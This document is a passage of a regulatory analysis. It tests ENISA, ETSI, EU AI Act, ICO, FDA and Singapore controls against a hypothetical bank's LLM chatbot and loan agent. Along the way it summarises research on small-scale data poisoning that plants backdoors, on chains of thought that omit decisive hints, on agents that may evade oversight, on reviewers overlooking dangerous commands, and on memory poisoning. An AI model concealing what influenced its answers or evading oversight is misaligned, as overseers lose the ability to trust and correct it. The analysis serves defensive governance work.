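Real attackers learn from their failures, so they could do better than this. Rando and colleagues recall that newer attacks also defeated the detectors researchers built for adversarial images. Detection works as one layer of protection, provided the bank also limits what the agent can do when a document gets past the detector.

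Defensive distillation failed more clearly, but not because of LLMs. An engineer trains one neural network, then trains a second on the probabilities the first produces instead of on plain labels. The second network is meant to react less to small changes in its input. ENISA mentioned the technique in 2021 as a way to help deep neural networks deal with evasion. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already broken it in 2017, using attacks that worked as well on distilled networks as on ordinary ones.

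Developers still use distillation, but mainly to make small, cheap models that imitate large ones. ENISA's broader control, choosing a more resilient model design, is worth keeping if it also covers the system around the model. No current LLM enforces a boundary between instructions and data, so the bank can't solve the problem just by picking another model.

The advice to enlarge the training data assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of it. If so, a developer who collects a thousand times as much text forces the attacker to produce a thousand times as much poisoned text. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments that contradict this assumption. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20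 times as much data as the smallest.

That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiments do not show that the number stays constant for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. ENISA had warned that more data helps less against backdoors than against poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance. But there is now too little evidence that the control defends against backdoors for it to pass on that basis.

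### Privacy controls that depend on a record

The protection that differential privacy gives depends on what counts as a record. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ by one record, *M* the training method and *S* any set of possible models. In its simplest form, the method satisfies differential privacy if

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

A small *ε* means an attacker who studies the model can learn little about whether a particular record was in the data. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise.

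For the scoring model, a record is one borrower's loan. For an LLM, it could be a sentence, a web page or everything about one person. Rando and colleagues emphasise that LLM training data contain many duplicates and near-duplicates, with no clear boundaries between items. If a fact about someone appears in *k* records, the factor in the formula becomes e^(kε). With *ε* = 1, the factor is 2.7 for one record but about 22,000 for ten, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

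Developers can apply the technique to an LLM, as Google did with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The model's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. Google likened its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, so ENISA's warning that differential privacy can greatly reduce performance still applies. The control needs amending to require developers to specify what the guarantee protects.

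Federated learning avoids collecting the data in one place. Several banks could each train a copy of a credit model on their own loans, then send only the changes in its weights to a central server, which averages them. Each bank sends twenty numbers per round if the model has twenty weights, but a full update for an LLM with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes.

The size is manageable for a large developer, but federated learning has mostly lost its purpose, because much of an LLM's training text comes from public web pages, which need no protection from being collected. It is more useful when firms adapt a finished model to private records, particularly if they train only a small add-on. It doesn't help a bank that buys access to a model, because the bank exposes its customers' data when it sends payslips to the supplier in prompts. The bank needs limits on what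 the supplier may store and reuse. ETSI requires the firm operating a system to tell users how it will use and store their data, including whether the data will be used for retraining.

ENISA's advice to return only the predicted class also limits what applicants can learn about a scoring model. If the bank shows a default probability, someone can change one answer at a time and see how the probability changes. Showing only "approved" or "refused" reveals at most one bit of information per attempt.

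The chatbot has no such short answer. A reply of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, could in principle carry

$$100\times\log_2 50{,}000\approx 1{,}560\ \text{bits}$$

Ordinary language is predictable, so the real figure is much lower, but it is still far more than one. The supplier can withhold token probabilities, and the bank can use fixed replies for sensitive questions. ENISA noted that attackers often need only minimal information. ETSI's equivalent is to evaluate whether a model's outputs would let someone reverse-engineer its non-public parts or training data. ETSI also gives query rate limits as an example of a control for models that developers offer to outside customers.

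### Controls and their techniques

The controls for machine learning have lasted better than many of the techniques ENISA listed for implementing them. ENISA partly anticipated this. It wrote that its controls "can be applied to all algorithms" but that their implementations, listed in an annex, might suit only some.

| Control | Technique in the annex | With an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the training data | RONI, which rejects samples that harm performance when added | Needs extra training runs to measure each sample's effect |
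| Check for poisoning | STRIP, which disturbs inputs and observes how random the predictions are | Relies on predicted classes |
| Choose a resilient design | Bagging, which combines models trained on different samples of the data | Multiplies the cost of training |
| Build explainable models | Regression in place of a deep neural network | Leaves no LLM |
| Modify inputs | Random changes to the data | Could turn an income of 31,000 into 37,000 |

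If the bank needs one second to retrain its scoring model, it can test the effect of each of 100,000 past loans in about 28 hours. But a single training run for an LLM can cost millions of dollars, according to Rando and colleagues, so a developer can't repeat it for each suspicious document. The developer has to use cheaper filters, which judge a document by its source or content without measuring its effect on the model.

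ENISA's claim about all algorithms is nearly right for the developer, for whom only two controls fail, but it leaves out who holds the model. Four more controls fail for the bank because it doesn't train the model, and they would also fail for a bank that bought access to another company's credit-scoring model.

### What ETSI kept and dropped

ETSI first published its baseline as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. That version had 13 principles and 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The European standard that followed in December, EN 304 223, has the same number of each. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

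The standard explicitly covers generative AI and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks. Its definition of an adversarial attack includes crafted inputs that cause "unintended outcomes" as well as errors, which fills the gap in ENISA's definition. ETSI still defines an AI system by its "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD had dropped two years earlier.

Counting loose matches, 26 of ENISA's 37 controls have a counterpart in ETSI's standard. They include 18 of the 21 organisational and technical controls but only 8 of the 16 for machine learning. The eight machine learning controls without a counterpart are adversarial training, random changes to inputs, larger data sets, freedom from bias, differential privacy, detection of adversarial inputs, federated learning and less transferable models.

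In place of most of these techniques, ETSI requires firms to design systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This requirement won't go out of date as quickly, but it helps engineers much less and doesn't specify how much a system must withstand. ETSI puts implementation examples and assessment methods in separate documents, which it can presumably revise more easily.

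The comparison partly supports the audit. Five of the six controls that fail for the bank have no ETSI counterpart. But ETSI did not set out to revise ENISA's list. It cites a later ENISA framework, from 2023, and probably omits bias because it focuses on security. Three controls that plainly still work, such as assessing applicable laws, also have no direct counterpart.

The table below reverses the comparison, starting from ETSI's principles. The middle column is a judgement about whether ENISA's controls already covered each principle's subject.

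| ETSI principle | In ENISA's list? | Examples of what ETSI added |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Yes | Training suited to each role |
| Secure design | Yes | Limits on the system's permissions elsewhere |
| Threats and risks | Yes | Risks from functions the system does not need |
| Human responsibility | Only explainable models | Human oversight, and outputs that people can assess easily |
| Assets | Yes | Connections between assets |
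| Infrastructure | Yes | Limits on the rate of queries |
| Supply chain | Yes | Repeat evaluations of released models |
| Documentation | Yes | Origins of public training data, and a log of prompt changes |
| Testing | Yes | Checks for unintended influence through outputs |
| Communication with users | No | Limitations, failure modes and uses of customers' data |
| Updates | Yes | Major updates treated as new versions |
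| Monitoring | Yes | Internal states of the system, where useful |
| Disposal | No | Secure deletion of data and configuration details |

ENISA's list covers 10 of the 13 principles, or 77%. This overstates its coverage, because the most important addition for agents, the limit on permissions, falls under secure design and so counts as covered. The gap on disposal is less surprising, since ENISA later acknowledged that its 2021 report and an earlier study did not fully cover the life cycle of AI systems.

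The control on training data survives in ETSI's requirements, but in a different form. ENISA wanted developers to assess whether their sources were trustworthy. ETSI accepts that developers who use public data will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where the data came from, and recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether it was in the training data.

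The standard is still incomplete for agents. It recommends building in the capability for human oversight, but no provision specifically requires a way to stop an agent partway through a task or a person's approval before an irreversible action, so the bank would have to add both.

The limit on permissions also depends on how a firm describes its agent. If the bank defines the loan agent's job as collecting documents and filing applications, an auditor can compare each permission with that job and question why the agent can email any address. A bank that describes the agent as an assistant for all banking tasks can defend almost any permission as "required for functionality".

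## Requirements for explanation and human oversight

ETSI's standard leaves it to the bank to add human approval to its agent. Any firm that does so needs staff who understand what they are approving. Older texts tried to ensure this by requiring explanations, a word they used for three things: which facts most affect a model's outputs in general, why it gave a particular output, and what the affected person needs to contest the decision. The bank can provide all three for its scoring model, but not for an LLM.

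### One refused applicant

Suppose an applicant who is average in every respect has a 4% estimated probability of default. In a logistic regression, each fact shifts another applicant's log-odds of default by

$$c_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

where *β* is the weight of the fact, *x* the applicant's value and *x̄* the average. The figures below are invented.

| Fact | Average | This applicant | Weight | Contribution |
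|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Income, in thousands | 30 | 20 | −0.05 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 2.2, which raises the probability from 4% to about 27%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%.

The weights show how each input affects the model's prediction, and the contributions explain this refusal. But suppose the applicant really earns 30,000 and a clerk mistyped the figure. With the correct income, her probability is about 19%, and the bank would approve the loan. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the income the bank used and reach someone who can correct it, but she doesn't need to know any of the weights.

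ENISA's 2021 definitions of explainability cover only explanations of the model. An algorithm is "globally explainable" if a user can identify the importance of each feature, and "locally explainable" if a user can explain why a specific input led to a specific output. ENISA wanted firms to build explainable models "even if it means simplifying them". It accepted that this could weaken security, because decisions that are easy to understand may also be easier for attackers to manipulate. For example, a loan applicant who learned the weights of a credit model could work out which debts to hide.

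Nobody can produce a table like the one above for an LLM, because none of its parameters stands for income or missed payments. Researchers can link some patterns inside these models to recognisable concepts, but not completely enough to give a loan officer a list of weights. Simplifying the model is still good advice for credit scoring, but a model simple enough to explain this way could not work as the bank's chatbot, which is why the audit of ENISA's controls marked this control "amended".

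### Six kinds of explanation in the UK guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), started from the needs of the person affected in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute and dated May 2020 (ICO, 2020). The part titled *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, about how an organisation governs its system, from outcome-based explanations, about what happened in a particular case. It also names six main types of explanation. The table applies these six types to a version of the loan agent that helps to assess applicants, and its verdicts are judgements.

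| Type | What the applicant learns | Verdict for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Amended: the bank can give the facts and rules it applied, but not the LLM's inner workings |
| Responsibility | Who is responsible and who can review the decision | Kept, though more companies are involved |
| Data | Which data the organisation used and how | Amended: covers the applicant's documents, but not training text that the bank has never seen |
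| Fairness | How the organisation prevents unfair treatment | Kept with a new method: change the name on an application and run it again |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | Kept with a new method: test complete applications |
| Impact | How the organisation considers effects on people | Kept |

Four of the six hold, mainly because they concern the organisation more than the model.

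The ICO's *Explaining AI in practice* recommends supplementary tools for "black box" systems. A common one calculates Shapley values, which measure how much a fact changes the result on average when someone adds it to every possible combination of the other facts. A computer can handle the 2^20 combinations of the scoring model's twenty facts, or about a million, but a payslip of 500 tokens has about 10^150, which is too many to test. The agent's builder could estimate the values from a sample, or divide the payslip into ten fields and test 1,024 combinations. This might show that the agent's result depended on the employer's name when it should have depended on net pay, but it would not show how the model used the name.

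The guidance was never a statutory code, and the ICO is reviewing it because of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, reports that the ICO published new draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026.

### When the model gives its own reasons

An LLM will give fluent reasons for its answer if asked. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both are text the model generates, and neither necessarily matches the process that produced the answer.

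In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers. Researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) cites this research in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which warns that a chain of thought may not faithfully explain an agent's actions.

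The hints were artificial and both models are now old, so the percentages don't transfer to a loan agent. But the experiment shows that a model can give a plausible explanation that omits a decisive influence on its answer. Newer models also solve more problems with little visible reasoning, so overseers have less to read.

Loan officers rationalise too, and banks have always accepted their written reasons even though nobody can inspect an officer's brain. The LLM is easier to test in one respect, because the bank can run it again with a single fact changed, whereas an officer cannot forget a file they have already seen. If the LLM recommends refusal "because income is unstable" and then recommends approval when only the applicant's name changes, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

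The bank should therefore treat the agent's reasons as possible explanations to check, and base its explanation to the applicant on records. It can show her what income the agent extracted, which document it came from, and which rule the bank then applied. She can compare these details with her payslip.

### Articles 13 and 86

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe any technical capability to provide information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". The provider of an LLM-based system could therefore say that its product has no such capability to describe.

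The main duty would still apply. For the scoring model, the instructions might explain that a score of 7% means a 7% probability of default within twelve months. For an agent that marks applications as "doubtful", they would need to explain what the label means, how often it is wrong, and which documents the agent tends to misread. A provider can write these instructions without understanding how the model works internally, so the duty is "kept with a new method". Compliance is hard to check, however, because the Act does not specify how much transparency is sufficient.

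Article 13 protects the bank as deployer but gives the applicant no direct protection. Her right to an explanation is in the European Commission's *Article 86*, under which someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

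An LLM's opacity doesn't necessarily prevent a bank from complying with Article 86, because the "main elements of the decision" need not include a model's weights. The bank can list those elements if the agent only extracts the applicant's income and a regression calculates the score, but it can't be sure what they were if the LLM reads the whole file and concludes that the applicant is unreliable. Keeping the LLM out of the final judgement may therefore be the best way to comply.

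The applicant probably cannot use this right until December 2027. The right depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which start to apply only then, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

### Five abilities of a human overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that a high-risk system must give the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the bank's three systems as if the Act classed all three as high-risk. "New method" again means "kept with a new method".

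| Ability | Scoring model | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Kept: compare forecasts with defaults | New method: read a sample of answers | New method: follow the log of actions as well as the result |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Kept: show officers cases where the score was wrong | Amended: the person likely to over-rely on it is the customer, who oversees nothing | New method: test whether staff notice errors |
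| Interpret the output correctly | Kept: the number has a defined meaning | New method: compare the answer with product documents | New method: describe each action and its effects in plain language |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Kept: the officer decides before anything happens | Amended: the customer has already read the answer | Amended: nobody can unsend an email, so approval has to come first |
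| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Kept: staff assess applications by hand | Kept: refer customers to staff | New method: define a safe state for each stage of the task |

Article 14 suits the scoring model because a person acts after the model produces an output and before that output has an effect. The chatbot's or agent's output may take effect before an overseer sees it.

Stopping the agent also takes more planning. If staff halt it after it submits a form but before it attaches the payslips, the bank may refuse the incomplete application. The builder could avoid this by having the agent draft the whole application and submit it in one step. The Commission's 2021 proposal required a way to interrupt the system, such as a stop button, and legislators later added the words about a safe state. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may lead agents to evade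 oversight, so the stop should cut off the agent's access rather than rely on the agent to obey.

Nothing in the list requires a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, however, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Oversight of other systems must match their risks, context and level of autonomy.

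### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose the bank required approval for each action anyway. An agent that takes 50 actions per application and handles eight applications a day takes 400 actions a day. At 30 seconds per action, a reviewer would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to check them. With 100 applications a day, the reviews would take almost 42 hours, so the bank would need more than five full-time reviewers.

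The reviews might not help much either. Article 14 defines automation bias as the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls overtrust. People also rely too heavily on predictive systems. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even the most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and only about 46% of the time when it was wrong.

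The best recent figures on agents come from software development. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe. If an agent made a mistake in 2% of its actions, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. At 30 seconds per request, the bank's reviewer would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes.

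An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in them. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, and might have taken more care with their own. A loan officer may be better at noticing a wrong income than a tester is at noticing a dangerous command. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and most still missed a danger Anthropic considered obvious.

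Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of users who stop approving each action. New users let the coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

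The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they first appear. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users simply had all the help they needed. Claude classified these reasons itself, and the data on experience come from one product used mostly for programming.

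### Singapore's rules in 2020 and 2026

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) had already tried to match human involvement to risk. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from 2020, distinguishes three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it.
- With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take control.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any possibility of human override.

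An organisation chooses the level of human oversight using a matrix of the probability and severity of harm. An online shop that recommends food can let its model run without human oversight because a bad recommendation does little harm. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose a human-over-the-loop approach.

The matrix is hard to apply to a whole agent because its actions carry different risks. Reading a payslip in the right folder is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the applicant could lose a loan if the agent submits a false income. If the bank rated the agent by its most dangerous action, a person would have to approve all 400 actions, while if it used an average, the agent could submit the income without anyone's approval.

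IMDA's framework for agents, first published in January 2026, still treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, but recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", such as high-stakes or irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes. IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

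In a footnote to its 2020 framework, the PDPC had already listed reversibility as another factor and noted that human approval would be unfeasible in high-speed trading. Reversibility is now the main test. The old matrix is best described as "amended", because it still works once the bank applies it to each kind of action separately.

The May 2026 update adds ways to check the reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very short reviews may indicate rubber-stamping. It also suggests denying actions by default when no supervisor is available.

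The override rate has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate, since it may be low simply because the agent is good. The bank could learn more by planting errors. If it put 100 false incomes into forms over a month and staff caught 14, the true detection rate would probably be between 7% and 21%. An outsider could repeat that test, whereas Article 14 only requires that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware of their bias. The European standard for human oversight, which Nannini and colleagues described in early 2026 as a confidential working draft, may eventually include a similar test.

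### Moving oversight away from single actions

Overseers could reduce this workload by setting an agent's permissions, requiring approval only at a few checkpoints and keeping the power to stop it. The loan agent, for example, might need approval only before it submits the form and before it sends a message to the applicant. Eight applications a day would then need 16 approvals. At five minutes each, these would take 80 minutes, less than half as long as approving every action, even though the reviewer would have ten times as long for each decision.

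There is some evidence that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger, but they are at least reading the plans.

The bank would lose the chance to catch mistakes between checkpoints. Suppose the agent mistakes a payslip showing a recent pay rise for a duplicate and discards it. Discarding it is reversible, so nobody has to approve it. The form that reaches the reviewer is consistent with the remaining payslips, and the only trace of the mistake is in the action log. The reviewer could catch it if the approval screen also listed the documents the agent left out, but the bank would have to anticipate that kind of mistake when designing the screen.

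The power to stop the agent is similarly limited, because somebody must notice a problem in time. The bank can use automated monitoring to raise an alarm, but then a person sees only the cases the monitor flags. An applicant whose file triggers no alarm may get no human attention before the final checkpoint.

Reviewers may also become worse at the job. Loan officers who see only completed forms get little practice at reading payslips, a skill they need when the agent is wrong. IMDA wants organisations to maintain employees' foundational skills for this reason. The bank could have each officer process a few applications a week by hand, without seeing the agent's version, and then compare the two.

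## Requirements for monitoring, change control, logging and incident reporting

Regulators wanted monitoring, change control, logging and incident reporting long before LLMs. Most of these duties prescribe a process, so a bank that uses an LLM agent can still carry them out, but it has to decide again what to measure, what counts as a change, what to record and what to report. Loan officers who process a few applications by hand also help with monitoring, because the bank can compare their results with the agent's to check whether it still reads payslips as well as it did when the bank bought it.

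### Measuring drift in a credit score

A model drifts when its inputs, or the link between inputs and outcomes, move away from what its developers tested. Banks often measure drift in a score with the population stability index. Analysts divide the scores into bands, then compare each band's share of applicants at development, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

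These figures are invented:

| Predicted default risk | At development | This month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 2–5% | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Over 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.118 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so the bank should look into this result. The bank gets this warning months before anyone defaults. But the index only tracks who is applying, so it can't show whether the scores are right. If a recession doubled the default rate among people with the same incomes and debts, the index would stay at zero. Banks therefore also need the outcomes analysis that US supervisors have expected since 2011.

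### Monitoring free text

The chatbot produces no score to divide into bands. The bank could use a classifier to sort customers' questions by topic and calculate the index over topics, but it would need different thresholds. With *B* bands or topics, *n* new cases and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average index of about (*B* − 1)/*n*. That is 0.0006 for four bands and 5,000 loan applicants, but 0.098 for 50 topics and 500 conversations. With the old thresholds, the bank would get a warning in many months when nothing had changed.

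Tracking topics also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so the bank can ask the chatbot the same 500 questions every week. Suppose the number of correct answers falls from 475 to 460, because 20 answers became wrong and five became right. If the chatbot had not changed, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The bank still needs to track topics, because a fixed set of questions can't detect when customers start asking about something new.

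For the agent, it can track the number of steps per application, how often the agent uses each tool and how often software blocks an action. Nannini and colleagues cite research on an "Agent Stability Index", which found that drift in multi-agent systems is measurable but not linear. A few stable months are therefore weak evidence that the next few will be stable.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Fraunhofer IAIS (2021), a German research institute, describes the equivalent duty in the 2021 proposal, which was meant to check that systems continued to comply. Neither version names a metric, so the duty counts as "kept with a new method". The adopted article also covers interaction with other AI systems where relevant, such as when an agent passes an income figure to a scoring model.

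### The FDA's plan for changes

Several years before ChatGPT, medical regulators had to decide when a changed model needs a new review. In 2019, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones, which change through a defined learning process. The agency had typically authorised locked algorithms. Its existing rules required a new submission for changes that significantly affected performance or safety, so a device that kept learning could have needed repeated reviews.

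The FDA sorted changes into three types: changes in performance, such as a breast-scan reader becoming more sensitive; changes in inputs, such as a heart monitor starting to use oxygen readings; and changes in intended use, such as a tool that aided diagnosis starting to make the diagnosis. The agency proposed that manufacturers set performance objectives and a protocol for changes in advance. It would review these once, and manufacturers could then make changes within them without another review.

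The agency thought this might require new legal powers, which Congress granted in December 2022. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* traces the final guidance of December 2024 to a draft from April 2023, and mentions an August 2024 draft that applies the same idea to devices without AI. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the most noteworthy change from the 2023 draft was the final version's title, which covered AI in general instead of only machine learning.

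The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan now has three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that manufacturers still need a new submission for some changes.

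The change-control requirement is "kept with a new method" for a manufacturer that can hold its LLM at a fixed version. The manufacturer can test a new version on stored cases and switch only if the results stay within the limits. If the supplier updates the model in place, the device changes before the manufacturer can run the protocol.

The 2019 definition of "locked" fits LLMs less well. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. An LLM with fixed parameters can give different answers to the same question, so it isn't locked, but it isn't adaptive either, because it doesn't learn between answers.

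A plan should also require the manufacturer to compare every version with the one that the regulator reviewed. If each update is compared only with the one before, and may be half a percentage point less accurate, ten updates can take a system from 95% to 90% accuracy without breaking the rule.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act has a similar test. Let *F* mean that the provider foresaw or planned a change in its initial conformity assessment, the check before sale. Let *C* mean that the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, and *P* that it alters the intended purpose. A change is a substantial modification if

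$$\neg F \wedge (C \vee P)$$

The system then needs a new assessment, and a bank that made the change itself can become the provider. The table applies the test to a version of the loan agent that is high-risk because it helps assess creditworthiness, and the answers are judgements.

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the LLM | Probably, unless the builder planned for updates and how to test them | Accuracy and robustness may both change |
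| A customer words a request differently | No | The request is an input, and the system stays the same |
| Bank staff correct a fee in the standing instructions | No, if the documentation allows such edits | The builder foresaw them |
| Bank staff tell the agent to judge applicants' characters | Probably | The task goes beyond what the builder assessed |
| The agent gains a tool for sending email | Probably, unless the builder had assessed it | It creates new risks for security and oversight |
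| The agent gains a memory that lasts between applications | Probably, unless the builder had assessed it | One customer's documents can affect another's application |
| An approved memory fills up | Unclear | The builder foresaw the memory but not its contents |

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters the agent's purpose, because one new sentence in the instructions can alter it and a new model with billions of different parameters may not.

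Nannini and colleagues treat it as ordinary behaviour when an agent chooses from a documented list of tools, learns within a session or fetches documents, provided that the builder foresaw, tested and documented that behaviour. They think unplanned retraining on data from use may count as a substantial modification. A memory that gradually changes what the agent does is harder to classify.

The European Commission's Blue Guide, its general guide to EU product rules, doesn't settle whether a system becomes a new product as its memory fills up. Under its test for software changes, a product counts as new if the change alters its functions or performance in a way the maker had not anticipated, the hazard changes or the risk increases, and somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service. The test suits software updates, which are released on a particular date, but no one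 releases a modified product when a system's memory fills up.

### Whether preset limits can contain drift

Nannini and colleagues argue that, because of this difficulty, providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. A provider has to show that its system stays within the behaviour it assessed. It can't show this if it can't distinguish drift from ordinary variation, so the agent fails the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

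The April 2026 paper describes the requirements as "currently" binding, but for the uses listed in Annex III they now apply only from December 2027.

The opposing view is that a provider doesn't have to trace every cause of drift if it sets limits in advance and keeps testing whether the agent stays within them. Article 43(4) of the Act partly supports this view. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes an audit method that turns legal requirements into measurable criteria and monitors them throughout a system's life.

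Nannini and colleagues recommend a minimum that includes regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, comparison of those snapshots with the original baseline, and thresholds that trigger a reassessment.

Technical limits on the agent's access still hold however its behavior drifts, but they don't stop it from entering the wrong income in the right file, so the bank needs tests to detect such errors. Suppose the share of applications with an error rises from 1% to 2%. If the bank checks 200 applications a month and raises an alarm at six or more errors, it will get false alarms in about 2% of months. It will have a 21% chance of detecting the rise in any given month, and detection will take nearly five months on average. If it checks 1,000 applications and raises the alarm at 17 or more errors, it will have a 78% chance of detecting the rise in the first month, with false alarms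 in about 3% of months.

Persistent memory is harder to test. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a hostile document can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, without a detectable anomaly at either point. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for threats that build up across sessions. Chu classified the papers working alone, so the survey's exact counts are less certain than this general gap in testing.

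The builder can avoid most of the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each application. The memory then can't carry drift from one customer to the next, and most of the remaining changes are to the model, instructions or tools, which can be dated and tested. Spain's data protection authority also wants agents' memories separated by user and purpose and subject to strict retention limits, though for privacy reasons. A returning customer would have to explain her circumstances again, which seems reasonable.

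Nannini and colleagues' argument is therefore sound for an agent whose behaviour depends on a growing memory that nobody can inspect. It doesn't rule out loan agents in general, because much of the untraceable drift comes from design choices that a builder can avoid.

### From model requests to an agent's run

Tracing a change also requires records. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and oversee its operation. *Record-Keeping*, from the appliedAI Institute, suggests using the logs to detect drift.

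Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was more specific in AIC4, its February 2021 catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. The table lists the six reliability criteria from Fraunhofer IAIS, with added verdicts for the loan agent.

| AIC4 criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resource planning for development | Kept | The builder can plan as before |
| Logging of model requests | Amended | The log also needs actions and memory |
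| Monitoring of model requests | Kept with a new method | Staff have to look for unusual text and sequences of actions |
| Corrective measures to the output | Amended | An authorised person can overwrite a score but can't unsend an email |
| Handling of AI-specific security incidents | Amended | The agent can cause harm without an attack |
| Backup and disaster recovery | Kept with a new method | Backups need instructions, tool settings and memory, and the bank can't copy a model it only rents |

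Three of the six hold, a survival rate of 50%, and all six are still worth having.

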